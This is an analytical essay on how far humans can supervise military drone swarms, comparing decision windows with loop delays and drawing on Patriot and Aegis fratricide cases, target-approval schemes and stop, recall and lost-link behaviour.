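An operator can save time by approving whatever the software proposes. If the software is usually right, checking its proposals seems to bring little benefit and delays the next decision. Researchers call the resulting overreliance automation bias. It includes missing a problem because the software gave no warning, and following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

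In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested people on a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 97 per cent for people without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it about two thirds of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

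The participants were students, not trained pilots, and the experiment did not test the effect of time pressure. Time pressure is likely to strengthen the tendency, because each check takes up a larger share of the available time. An operator with 20 requests to decide in one minute has three seconds for each. That may be enough to read a recommendation but hardly enough to compare it with a picture and a map.

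The OFFSET commanders sometimes had the opposite problem of distrusting the software. During tests that mixed real and simulated drones, one commander stopped trusting the automatic choice of vehicles because the software might launch a real drone while people were standing nearby. The commander had to go through the vehicles one by one and described feeling "red lined". The distrust was justified, but it removed the main advantage of commanding a swarm. An operator needs to know when the software is likely to be wrong, and a display can help by showing how uncertain its output is and what information is missing.

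The operator's picture of the situation may come from the same software that recommends what to do. In a review of human-swarm teaming in emergencies, *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) emphasises that an interface has already filtered, combined and ranked what an operator sees. If the software wrongly labels a tractor as a military vehicle and then proposes to follow it, the operator cannot use that label to check the proposal independently. Longo also warns that operators may remain formally responsible but lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree. An approval button that appears for only three seconds would be an example.

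### What better interfaces can save

Defenders of swarms can reply that many of these delays come from poor interfaces, which engineers can improve. CCAST's experience partly supports them. Between its last two field exercises, the number of tactics issued per shift rose from 33 to 147. Walker and colleagues consider faster menus and better mission plans the most likely explanation. But the final exercise also had more vehicles and gave the team more time to practise, and the number of tactics does not show how many were right.

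CCAST also added icons to mark vehicles with certain faults, and it let operators see a vehicle's queue of orders by pointing at the vehicle. These changes may have saved more time than the faster menus, because they helped operators understand why a vehicle was not responding. Walker and colleagues do not say how many seconds the changes saved. They conclude that designers should first build good tools for controlling single vehicles, since operators fall back on those tools when something fails, and then extend them to the swarm as the automation matures.

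More recent tests also tend to leave out either speed or error. Wattearachchi and colleagues had 31 people use a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots to a target past hazards that could disable them. The participants received warnings, marked dangerous areas on a map and swiped to push stuck robots. In nearly 94 per cent of the tasks, more than half of the robots stayed active, and in nearly 67 per cent, more than half reached the target. These results cover success and losses but not how quickly people responded to a warning. There was also no other interface for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the design.

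Voice commands might let operators enter orders faster. The CCAST team planned to rely on them, with a fixed grammar that put the vehicles first, then the action, then the place. It dropped them because an ageing recognition program, uneven microphones and noisy rooms caused too many errors. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but a better program would solve only part of the problem. The commanders also had to talk to safety staff and other colleagues, and they often ignored the system's spoken messages because they were already listening to somebody else.

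Language-model assistants, which were not yet in common use during OFFSET's last exercise, could help operators understand what a swarm is doing as well as enter orders. Instead of inspecting each drone, an operator could ask why six had stopped and receive a short answer with a suggested order. But the assistant would need data that CCAST's central program often lacked. If the vehicles' positions are half a minute old, a summary of them will be at least that old.

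The assistant's mistakes also limit how much time it can save. Suppose it cuts the time the operator needs for each request from ten seconds to four. Twenty requests then take 80 seconds instead of 200. If 5 per cent of its proposals are wrong and the operator accepts them all, one of the 20 orders will be wrong on average. An operator who looks at the original pictures will catch more of the errors but lose much of the time saved. A useful test would therefore have to include wrong proposals and measure both how many of them operators accept and how fast they work.

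How much checking is worthwhile depends on whether a mistake can be corrected. If a drone photographs the wrong truck, the operator loses a little time and can send the drone to another truck. An attack on the wrong truck cannot be undone, so the operator needs the extra six seconds to look at the picture before ordering an attack.

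## Which military tasks leave enough time for a human decision

A person's ability to control a swarm in a given task depends first on whether the loop delay is shorter than the decision window. Six seconds spent checking a picture hardly matter in a search that lasts all afternoon, but they may be most of the time available when a missile is approaching a ship.

### Comparing the delay with the window

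Let *ℓ* be the latency in each direction, *D* the operator's decision time and *S* the settling time. If the operator has to see the result of each correction before choosing the next, *n* corrections fit into a window *W* only if

*n*(2*ℓ* + *D* + *S*) ≤ *W*.

Suppose the link takes 1 second each way, the decision 15 seconds and settling 30 seconds. The loop delay is then 47 seconds. One second is long for a radio message, but it leaves some room for queues and old position reports. Thirty seconds is enough for an order to spread quickly and for drones with a top speed of 10 metres per second to move about 250 metres.

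Faster drones attacking from 2 kilometres away at 25 metres per second reach the target in 80 seconds. That is enough time for one correction, but two would take 94 seconds. If something changes when the drones are 200 metres from the target, only 8 seconds remain, which is too short for a correction. A missile flying at 300 metres per second that the defenders first see 10 kilometres away arrives after 33 seconds, 14 seconds before the swarm could complete its response.

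The same calculation gives the minimum distance at which the operator must receive information. At 25 metres per second, the drones cover 1,175 metres in 47 seconds, so anything that would change the operator's mind must be visible before they get that close. For the missile, the distance is about 14 kilometres.

Operators can save time by starting on a second decision as soon as they send the first order, without waiting for its results. The second order then takes full effect after 62 seconds instead of 94. This works well when the orders go to separate groups of drones. Sending both to the same drones is riskier, because the second order may split the swarm and the operator has to choose it without knowing what the first one achieved.

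### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows, under different assumptions, how many corrections fit one after another into the 80 seconds of the drone attack and the 33 seconds of the missile's approach.

| Assumption changed | Loop delay | Fit into 80 s | Fit into 33 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 s | 1 | 0 |
| Link takes 0.1 s each way | 45.2 s | 1 | 0 |
| Link takes 10 s each way | 65 s | 1 | 0 |
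| Decision takes 5 s | 37 s | 2 | 0 |
| Settling takes 10 s | 27 s | 2 | 1 |
| Drones only have to turn away (2 s) | 19 s | 4 | 1 |
| Request is last of 20 in a queue (200 s) | 232 s | 0 | 0 |

A faster radio makes almost no difference. Even with a ten-second link delay, the operator has time for one correction during the drone attack, but no correction is possible if the link breaks. In the basic case, settling time matters most, which favours orders that only a few nearby drones have to carry out. When requests queue, the operator's decision time matters most.

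An order to turn away has the shortest loop, but an operator who needs 15 seconds to decide must notice the problem while the drones are at least 475 metres from the target. An operator who is already watching the right picture and decides in 2 seconds can still stop them at 150 metres. But nobody can watch every picture that closely if twenty drones attack at once.

Average times are a poor basis for planning. If nine decisions in ten take 15 seconds and the tenth takes a minute, the loop delay in that tenth case is 92 seconds, and the correction arrives after the attack. The speed of the drones is also uncertain, but it affects the result less here. At 110 kilometres per hour (about 31 metres per second), the speed at which Ukrainian drones lost their Starlink connection, an attack from 2 kilometres takes 65 seconds, which still leaves time for one correction.

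### Sorting the tasks

Verbruggen claims that many military applications need constant control or time-critical decisions. Testing this claim requires knowing how much time each task typically leaves for a decision. For reconnaissance, one example comes from the Red Sea, where the Houthis, a Yemeni militia, began attacking ships in late 2023 and used surveillance drones to find targets. Rear Admiral Mark Miguez, who commanded an American carrier group, recalled that a missile attack would follow five or ten minutes after his ships detected such a drone, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, a transcript of a CBS television report. The other speeds and distances in this table are assumptions.

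| Task | Situation | Window | Corrections that fit | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Missile at 300 m/s, seen at 10 km | 33 s | 0 | Time-critical |
| Defence against drones | Drone at 50 m/s, seen at 3 km | 60 s | 1 | Time-critical |
| Swarm against swarm | Both at 25 m/s, 2 km apart | 40 s | 0 | Time-critical, then constant control |
| Attack on a moving vehicle | Truck at 15 m/s, 1 km from cover | 67 s | 1 | Time-critical, then constant control |
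| Attack where civilians may appear | Person appears when drones are 200 m away | 8 s | 0 | Time-critical |
| Suppression of air defences | Launcher needs 5 minutes to drive off | 300 s | 6 | Time-critical |
| Reconnaissance for a strike | Red Sea figure | 300–600 s | 6–12 | Mostly neither |
| Sea mines | Ship at 10 m/s, heard at 2 km; sound link of 10 s each way | 200 s | 3 | Time-critical when a ship approaches |
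| Supply | Drone can hover for 10 minutes | 600 s | 12 | Neither |

Most of these missions involve several decisions, and the time available for each varies widely. Commanders who send a swarm against an air defence site may have hours to choose the site but only minutes to attack a launcher before it moves. If the site fires at the swarm, the drones have about half a minute to evade, and waiting for an operator would use up most of it. Operators usually have plenty of time when laying or clearing mines, but not when deciding whether a mine should attack an approaching ship. A reconnaissance drone can often go back for a second look, unless it is following a car that may turn off at the next junction.

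An operator cannot constantly control a whole swarm under these assumptions. If the link and the settling time are treated as a single delay of 32 seconds, which is a crude simplification, the operator in the earlier steering model can make corrections without overshooting only on a time scale of about 87 seconds. That is too slow to win a dogfight or follow a truck that dodges between buildings. Software has to do this steering unless the operator takes over a single drone on a fast link.

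Verbruggen's claim therefore holds for most defence and for the final stage of nearly every attack, but not for supply, much reconnaissance or choosing where to send a swarm. Her warning is more useful when applied to individual decisions than to whole missions.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Armed forces have decades of experience supervising weapons with a minute or less to act, though not with swarms. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) notes that the US Army's Patriot air defence system and the Navy's Aegis system can both, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

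In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among ordinary aircraft, where misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles because people could not complete the steps of an engagement in time, and afterwards the Army came to trust it too much.

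On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both people on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The descending aircraft's flight path matched the computer's very broad description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the display showed such a missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, most likely because of a power failure in the Tornado's equipment.

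The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They had no wide view of the airspace because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They also had not loaded the codes for a second type of identification query. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the previous day, according to FlightGlobal, which may have made it easier for them to believe they were facing another.

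The deadline existed only because the Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. A real missile would have forced a decision within about a minute, but a Tornado flying home didn't require a quick decision. Anyone who argues that a decision was too urgent for careful identification is assuming that the identification was already right.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. This also failed when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

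The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot's missile defence was a substantial success, with eight interceptions and a ninth probable. Patriot also mistakenly fired on two coalition aircraft, which was only one per 20,500 sorties. But because enemy missiles were so rare, those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of its engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Board thought that a largely automatic design would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

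After the second shooting, the Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time to ask, and says it effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction was never tested.

One general described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very bad at this kind of supervision, and that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Operators who must spend most of that minute working out what is happening have little time left to make a decision.

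### Aegis and decisions in fifteen seconds

Aegis gives commanders more influence in advance than Patriot does. Verbruggen explains that Aegis commanders set limits for each mission, while Patriot crews choose from a few preset modes, and that a person must insert a physical key before Aegis can fire a missile.

The Red Sea fighting shows how little time can remain for a human decision. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS that Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles fly at about five times the speed of sound. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said his crew could see one when it was one to two minutes away, which left him 9 to 15 seconds to decide. That is at most a quarter of the missile's remaining flight time. Identifying the missile and flying an interceptor to it presumably take up most of the rest. By early 2024 the Navy had shot down more than 95 Houthi drones and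 missiles, so trained crews can make decisions at this speed repeatedly.

A ballistic missile from Yemen is easy to identify because nothing else looks like it. Drones are harder to identify because they fly like aircraft, a serving officer says in Ziezulewicz (2025), *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*. A former destroyer captain adds that operators or radars sometimes swap the labels of a drone and a friendly jet, so crews have to check again, which is very hard when there are fifteen aircraft in the sky as well as missiles and drones. Between 10 and 20 people on watch in a ship's combat information centre share this work.

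When an incoming missile is too close, no captain can decide in time. Lendon reports in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the automated Phalanx gun stopped it. At 300 metres per second, it would have been a little over five seconds from impact.

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier. One crew ejected before a missile hit their jet, and a second missile narrowly missed the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the identification system and the data link had been failing for weeks, and that the sailors on watch did not know the identification system was down. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) says that the battle watch captain gave no order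 to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Confusion among people, rather than slow radio, caused this delay, which was more than six times the 47-second loop delay assumed for the swarm.

Having several minutes does not guarantee a good decision either. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*. For 3 minutes and 45 seconds, one team tried to identify it while another fought Iranian boats, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. A sailor checked the published flight schedule but overlooked the flight. The dark room, the schedule's two time zones and the flight's late departure contributed to the mistake, according to the Naval History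 and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. Judged only by the time window and the delays, the crew had enough time, but they were doing too much at once and misread their data.

### What carries over to swarms

The difficulty of supervising a system that is usually right should carry over to drone swarms almost unchanged, because it concerns people rather than missiles. Failing links and missing data should also remain a problem, as they were for the commanders of DARPA's experimental swarms. Much as with the order to make launchers "ready", an operator who sends drones to a village for a closer look may start an attack without meaning to if the drones have standing permission to attack whatever matches a description.

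Other differences make swarms harder to supervise. Patriot and Aegis defend a known place, and their crews work close to the launchers or aboard the same ship. An interceptor can launch moments after the decision, whereas a swarm may need half a minute to regroup. There are also more kinds of things for software to confuse on a street than in the sky.

Many drones are slow and can circle while the operator checks the target, so waiting does little harm if the target is neither escaping nor about to attack. This gives swarms an advantage over a Patriot crew, which cannot delay when it believes a missile is coming. The size of the advantage depends on the enemy's air defences, since a circling drone is easier to hit.

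### Two opposite conclusions

Verbruggen infers from the short time available for decisions that swarms may be unsuitable for urgent tasks. Armed forces have mostly concluded the opposite for defence and let the machine act under supervision. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can operate this way, because attacks can come too fast for a person to respond, according to a working paper from CNAS, an American think tank. US policy contains no general requirement to keep a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass ballistic missile attack, which could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot. These examples do not justify removing people wherever time is short, though the need for speed could easily be used to argue for that.

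The best reply to Verbruggen is that the window for intervening usually depends on the task rather than on the use of a swarm. A pilot with a single drone also has 8 seconds when somebody steps into view 200 metres ahead. Swarms are at a disadvantage only when the window is long enough to redirect one drone but too short to redirect the group. With the same link and decision times, and 5 seconds for one drone to respond, this happens when the window is between 22 and 47 seconds. Even then, an operator can often order just the nearest drone to act. Keeping swarms out of defence could also leave a ship or base with fewer ways to stop an enemy swarm, which would arrive just as quickly.

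A larger problem with the argument from speed is that even when a person may decide too late, the machine may decide wrongly. In the Tornado case, waiting a few more seconds would probably have been better than a fast decision by either a person or a machine.

Much therefore depends on what happens if nobody fires. A defending ship may sink if it waits too long, while an attacking swarm usually just loses a target, which it may find again. The attacking commander also chose when to begin, so the argument for firing without a human decision is much stronger for defence than for attack. Fights between swarms fall somewhere in between. Shooting down the wrong aircraft is a small mistake if no one is aboard, but crewed aircraft may be using the same airspace.

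Supporters of automation can fairly answer that people make these mistakes too. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and unnamed people familiar with the matter suspect that at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter was involved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. In December an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 after drone and missile attacks near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026). These cases don't show whether software would have done better, because nobody has published error rates for people and machines facing the same contacts.

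Certification could supply some of those figures. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to require developers to show, before the military awards a contract, where a weapon can be trusted and under what conditions it is most likely to fail. The Tornado shooting suggests that the tests would have to be specific to where the weapon will be used. Patriot's programmers based its description of anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, and the British inquiry thought they should have narrowed it to the threat from Iraq. A swarm certified against tanks in open desert could be unreliable among tractors and delivery vans.

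Both conclusions also treat control as a single choice for the whole mission. Scharre suggests varying the form of control by phase and by type of decision; for example, one person might set goals while another approves the use of force. In an attack from 2 kilometres, the operator could confirm the target during the first half-minute and leave collision avoidance and evasion to the drones throughout. If a new target appeared in the last 200 metres, the operator would still have no time for a considered decision. Since the attackers could break off, the lack of time would be a reason not to attack it.

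## Limits set before launch, approval of targets and recall

If a swarm cannot carry out new orders quickly enough during an attack, people can make the important decisions earlier. A commander can choose a tactic already stored on the drones, confine them to an area, or approve each target just before the final run. Alternatively, with a central planner, the operator only has to change one plan. Each method leaves something hard to change later.

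| Method | What the person decides | When | What is hard to change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of tactics | Which prepared tactic to use, and where | Before launch or in flight | How the tactic works |
| Limits on area, time and target type | Where, for how long and against what the drones may act | Before launch | Which objects they attack, if nobody approves targets |
| Approval of each target | Whether to attack this object | Seconds or minutes before impact | The attack, once the final run has begun |
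| Central or hierarchical command | Goals, which a planner turns into tasks | Throughout, while the links work | The last plan, if the planner or its links fail |

### Tactics the drones already carry

*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes several ways to command a swarm. In tests, robots could already go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them, but only because programmers had defined "red thing" and "protective boundary". The robots could not carry out an order to take a hill.

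Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare a library of behaviours to the standing procedures that armies write for routine operations. Both make responses more predictable, but the people who write them cannot foresee how a battle will develop. A library becomes harder to use when a situation requires a behaviour that nobody has programmed.

Verbruggen objects that preset tactics carry the designer's intent. Suppose the designers of a "guard this building" tactic had a battlefield in mind and made the drones attack any vehicle that came within 100 metres. A commander who uses the tactic to protect a clinic may only want the drones to report vehicles, but they would attack an arriving ambulance because the designers programmed them to. Something similar happened with the Patriot air defence system, whose programmers had described anti-radiation missiles so broadly that a British Tornado matched the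 description.

The objection is strong, but training and adjustable settings can weaken it. The commanders in DARPA's final exercise had helped develop their system, so they probably knew what its tactics would do. Other commanders would need to rehearse each tactic in simulation and be able to change details such as the 100 metres.

The Pentagon wants commanders to direct autonomous vehicles in plain language instead of through menus. In January 2026 it launched a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which its Defense Innovation Unit runs with two partners (DIU, 2026). A commander would state the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities, and software would turn them into tasks for a mixed fleet. Newsroom America reported in November that the evaluation covered how well operators can task, manage and understand the vehicles. The Pentagon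 did not explain in either announcement how an operator would approve targets.

An order in plain language may be closer to what the commander means, but the software still has to interpret it. "Stop traffic on the bridge" could mean watching the bridge, blocking it or bombing it. Before launch, a commander can read the software's plan and correct a wrong interpretation, but there may be no time to do this during an attack.

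### Limits on area, time and target type

Limits leave the drones free to choose their own routes. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones that an aircraft drops from a canister, it asked for a flight plan for each drone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the drones worked out their paths in flight, so the planners had to think in terms of a "box" of airspace.

A drone can check an area limit by itself, without a link to the operator. *Powered by Hivemind*, by the American company Shield AI, describes the company's tests of zones that an aircraft must stay inside or keep out of. But the drone needs to know its own position, and if an enemy jams satellite navigation, it may have to estimate that position from its own movement. With an assumed error of 2 per cent of the distance flown, the drone may be 200 metres off after 10 kilometres. It could then hit a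 village 150 metres outside the zone while its software showed the drone inside, unless the commander had allowed a wider margin.

Target type is harder to check. In June 2026 the Pentagon tested whether drones in its Swarm Forge competition could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations as targets, according to a Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, which InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) reproduces in Ukrainian. A Pentagon official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert. The human commanders rejected the targets. A simple position check should also have ruled them out, but it would not have protected a pickup inside the area.

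Even accurate recognition can produce many wrong targets where military vehicles are rare. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian ones for military. In an area with 5 military and 500 civilian vehicles, it would propose about 5 of each as targets. Patriot had the same problem in a sky full of friendly aircraft. A limit on target type that works at the front may therefore be unsafe in a town.

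In a Swedish test in January 2026, people set limits for a drone but did not approve its target. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. According to a Ukrainian summary of the article, InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), people also set the parameters and pressed a button to start. The drone found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. A pilot stood by with a working link but never took over. One success on a test range is not enough to estimate an error rate.

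Russia may already be letting software choose the final target in combat. Ukrainian investigators who examined wreckage from several attacks believe they can prove this, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. In one of those attacks, on 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians.

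### Approval just before the final run

Approving each target keeps a person's judgement much closer to the moment of impact. In the Bloomberg article, Manson describes a demonstration by the software company Auterion on a farm in Maryland. Five quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosives took off and formed a V. On a hand-held screen showing the view from the lead drone's camera, the operator picked five patches of pixels on a Cold War tank, then lifted a safety cover and pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each tracking its own patch, and hit the tank one after another.

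The final run takes 8 seconds at an assumed speed of 25 metres per second. An operator who needs 15 seconds for a considered decision could not make one in that time, so handing over control at this point sacrifices little human judgement. The remaining risk is that the drones lose the right target. If smoke hides the tank or another vehicle passes in front of it, the software must identify which pixels still belong to the tank.

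This method also shortens the queue of requests, because the operator's work grows with the number of targets instead of the number of drones. In Maryland, the operator had to judge only one target for five drones. Janes reported that at an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025, an operator marked four vehicles for a swarm of at least 20 drones using Auterion's software, and drones then attacked the vehicles independently. At ten seconds per target, an operator can approve four vehicles in 40 seconds, but the queue is long again if every drone has a different target.

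Shield AI and the European manufacturer Destinus let the operator change the target during the flight. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* reports that their aircraft took off with preloaded plans and adapted to updates in the air. A V-BAT reconnaissance drone relayed messages and sent new target information to a Hornet strike drone, which worked out a new low-altitude route. Shield AI (2026) announced in June that, in a later test in Segovia, Spain, the Hornet made its final dive on the operator's command. The company published no figures for how long the updates took or how often they failed.

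An operator can also ask for more information before deciding. In CODE, an earlier DARPA project that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, the aircraft recommended actions, and a person could approve them, reject them or send the group to collect more data. An operator who asks for more data can still approve the target later, as long as the drones can wait.

Developers describe these arrangements inconsistently. The Pentagon official told Bloomberg that people in the Swarm Forge trials are "on the loop", even though a commander confirms each target. Shield AI uses the same term for tests in which the operator ordered the dive. If the drones don't attack unless the operator acts, the operator is "in the loop" for that decision, whatever the developer calls it.

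### How far current systems are swarms

Ukraine has the most combat experience with such software. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe a system in which software helps pick the drone with the best location, payload and chance of survival, while the operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage. They write that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. That figure does not show how many of those missions involved drones coordinating with one another, and Fink and Westlake themselves develop such systems.

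*Drone Swarms Go to War* gives a more specific account of small groups of drones with Swarmer's software that decide among themselves which attacks first and when. Of the systems now in use, these come closest to a swarm in the strict sense, in which drones coordinate in flight without a leader. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that drones with his company's technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, but those drones fly individually.

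Hitting several targets at once does not prove that drones are coordinating. In January 2026, a single operator commanded three drones that used live warheads to destroy three targets in Florida, according to Auterion (2026). The drones may have coordinated, but they could have achieved the same result by following separate instructions.

| System | Swarm in the strict sense? | Last human decision |
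|---|---|---|
| Swarmer's software in Ukraine | Probably, in small groups | Confirming the target |
| Auterion in Maryland | Doubtful, because a lead drone guided the group | Pressing the button 200 m from the tank |
| Auterion in Ukraine | No, the drones fly singly | Confirming the target, according to Meier |
| Shield AI and Destinus | Unclear, though software coordinated a small team | Ordering the final dive |
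| Swedish test | No, there was one drone | Pressing the start button |
| Pentagon's orchestrator | Depends on the software it chooses | Not announced |

When the drones choose the moment of attack, they may strike some time after an operator confirms the target. Suppose an operator confirms a truck as a target, and the group sends its first drone at once and the second 40 seconds later. If people come to help the driver in the meantime, the second drone attacks a scene the operator never saw. An approval should therefore expire after a short time or cover only one strike.

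### Central command as a remedy

In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) of the German Aerospace Center argue for central command in missions where failure would have severe consequences. They point out that a central planner can compare the capabilities of all the drones and quickly send each one a new task. Its decisions are also easier to reproduce and audit. Changing what a decentralised swarm does often means changing the rules on every drone, which they consider slower.

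Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, by contrast, say that centralised swarms tend to respond more slowly, because a controller has to turn each command into instructions for every robot, and the operator may have to give commands more often. Both views could be right if they refer to different kinds of command. A broadcast is fast when the drones are already programmed with the right behaviour, but a planner can also respond to situations nobody has programmed them for. Neither view is based on a timed comparison.

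Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich overstate their case when they conclude that centralised architectures with backups do better on every measure. They rate these architectures only "medium" for fault tolerance and communication robustness, and decentralised ones "high" for both. They also suggest delegating decisions and letting drones act on their own within broad commands. Those changes would make the architecture a hybrid, a type they rate "low" for how well it integrates a human operator.

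Backups protect a swarm against the loss of its controller, but not against jamming that cuts all its links. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe simple rules of succession, such as passing control to the drone with the lowest tail number. Suppose the enemy has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the controller during an attack. With two backups that face the same risk independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.8 per cent. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that jamming cuts all the links, the swarm loses central command in at least 10 per cent of attacks, however many backups it has.

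Succession can also leave a swarm with two controllers. If jamming splits the group, the part that has lost contact chooses a new controller while the old one still directs the rest. The operator may be able to reach only one of them. Hierarchical command avoids dependence on a single planner, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that orders take longer to pass through squad leaders as the group grows, so this structure works best in small groups.

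### Stop and recall orders

Stopping a swarm can be much faster than redirecting it, because the drones do not have to agree on anything. Each drone that receives a broadcast stop order can brake or turn aside by itself. If *ℓ* is the link delay in one direction, *v* the drone's speed and *a* its braking, a quadcopter needs a distance of

*d* = *vℓ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to come to a halt after the operator sends the order. A fixed-wing drone cannot halt, but it can turn through a right angle within its turning radius. The speeds, braking and bank angle in this table are assumptions.

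| Drone | Distance with 0.1 s link delay | Distance with 1 s link delay |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter at 10 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² | 18 m | 27 m |
| Quadcopter at 25 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² | 65 m | 88 m |
| Fixed-wing drone at 40 m/s, banked at 45 degrees | 167 m | 203 m |

These distances do not account for the operator's reaction time. If the operator takes 2 seconds to react, the faster quadcopter travels another 50 metres. A diving drone also needs enough height to pull out.

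Some drones will miss a stop order. If 40 drones each miss 40 per cent of messages, as in the flights by Phillips and colleagues, a single broadcast leaves about 16 of them still attacking. Sending it three times within a second leaves two or three. Eight broadcasts at half-second intervals will probably reach them all, but drones flying at 25 metres per second cover about 88 metres between the first broadcast and the last. It hardly matters if one drone misses an order to take a closer look at a truck, but a stop order has failed if even one armed drone carries on.

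A stop order relayed from drone to drone can arrive late or not at all. If each link delivers 60 per cent of messages and drones retry every half-second, the order takes about 8 seconds on average to pass through ten links. In that time the leading drones fly 200 metres. They are closest to the target and may also be the last to receive the order. Drones should forward a stop order before they obey it, since a drone that lands or turns away first may cut off others. If the network has already split, the order may never reach one of the groups.

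Recalling a drone is harder than stopping it, because the drone has to find its way back and have enough energy for the journey. A drone with 20 minutes of battery at 25 metres per second can fly 30 kilometres. If it flies straight out for more than 10 minutes, it will be over 15 kilometres from its launch point and won't have enough battery to return. An operator who recalls it after that needs somewhere else for it to land, preferably away from people if it is carrying explosives.

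An enemy could forge a stop order and end an attack for less than the cost of a missile, so the drones must check who sent the order. But they should not need a second commander's permission to stop, because a broadcast stop order is useful for its speed, and waiting for permission would remove that advantage.

### What drones do when the link breaks

If a drone stops hearing from its operator, nobody can stop it or approve a new target, and its lost-link behaviour takes over.

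| Behaviour | Advantage | Effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Ends the attack without an order | Sends the drones home and may reveal the launch site |
| Loiter | Gives the link time to recover | Keeps the drones in place while their batteries run down |
| Self-destruct | Keeps the drone out of enemy hands | Destroys the swarm and drops debris below |
| Continue | Completes the mission | Does not prevent the attack, but prevents recall |

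According to Defence Blog, a Hornet that loses contact may return home or revert to its preprogrammed mission, but it cannot otherwise respond to new information. To return or loiter, a drone must also know roughly where it is. If the enemy jams satellite navigation as well as the command link, the drone may drift while it circles or miss its landing place.

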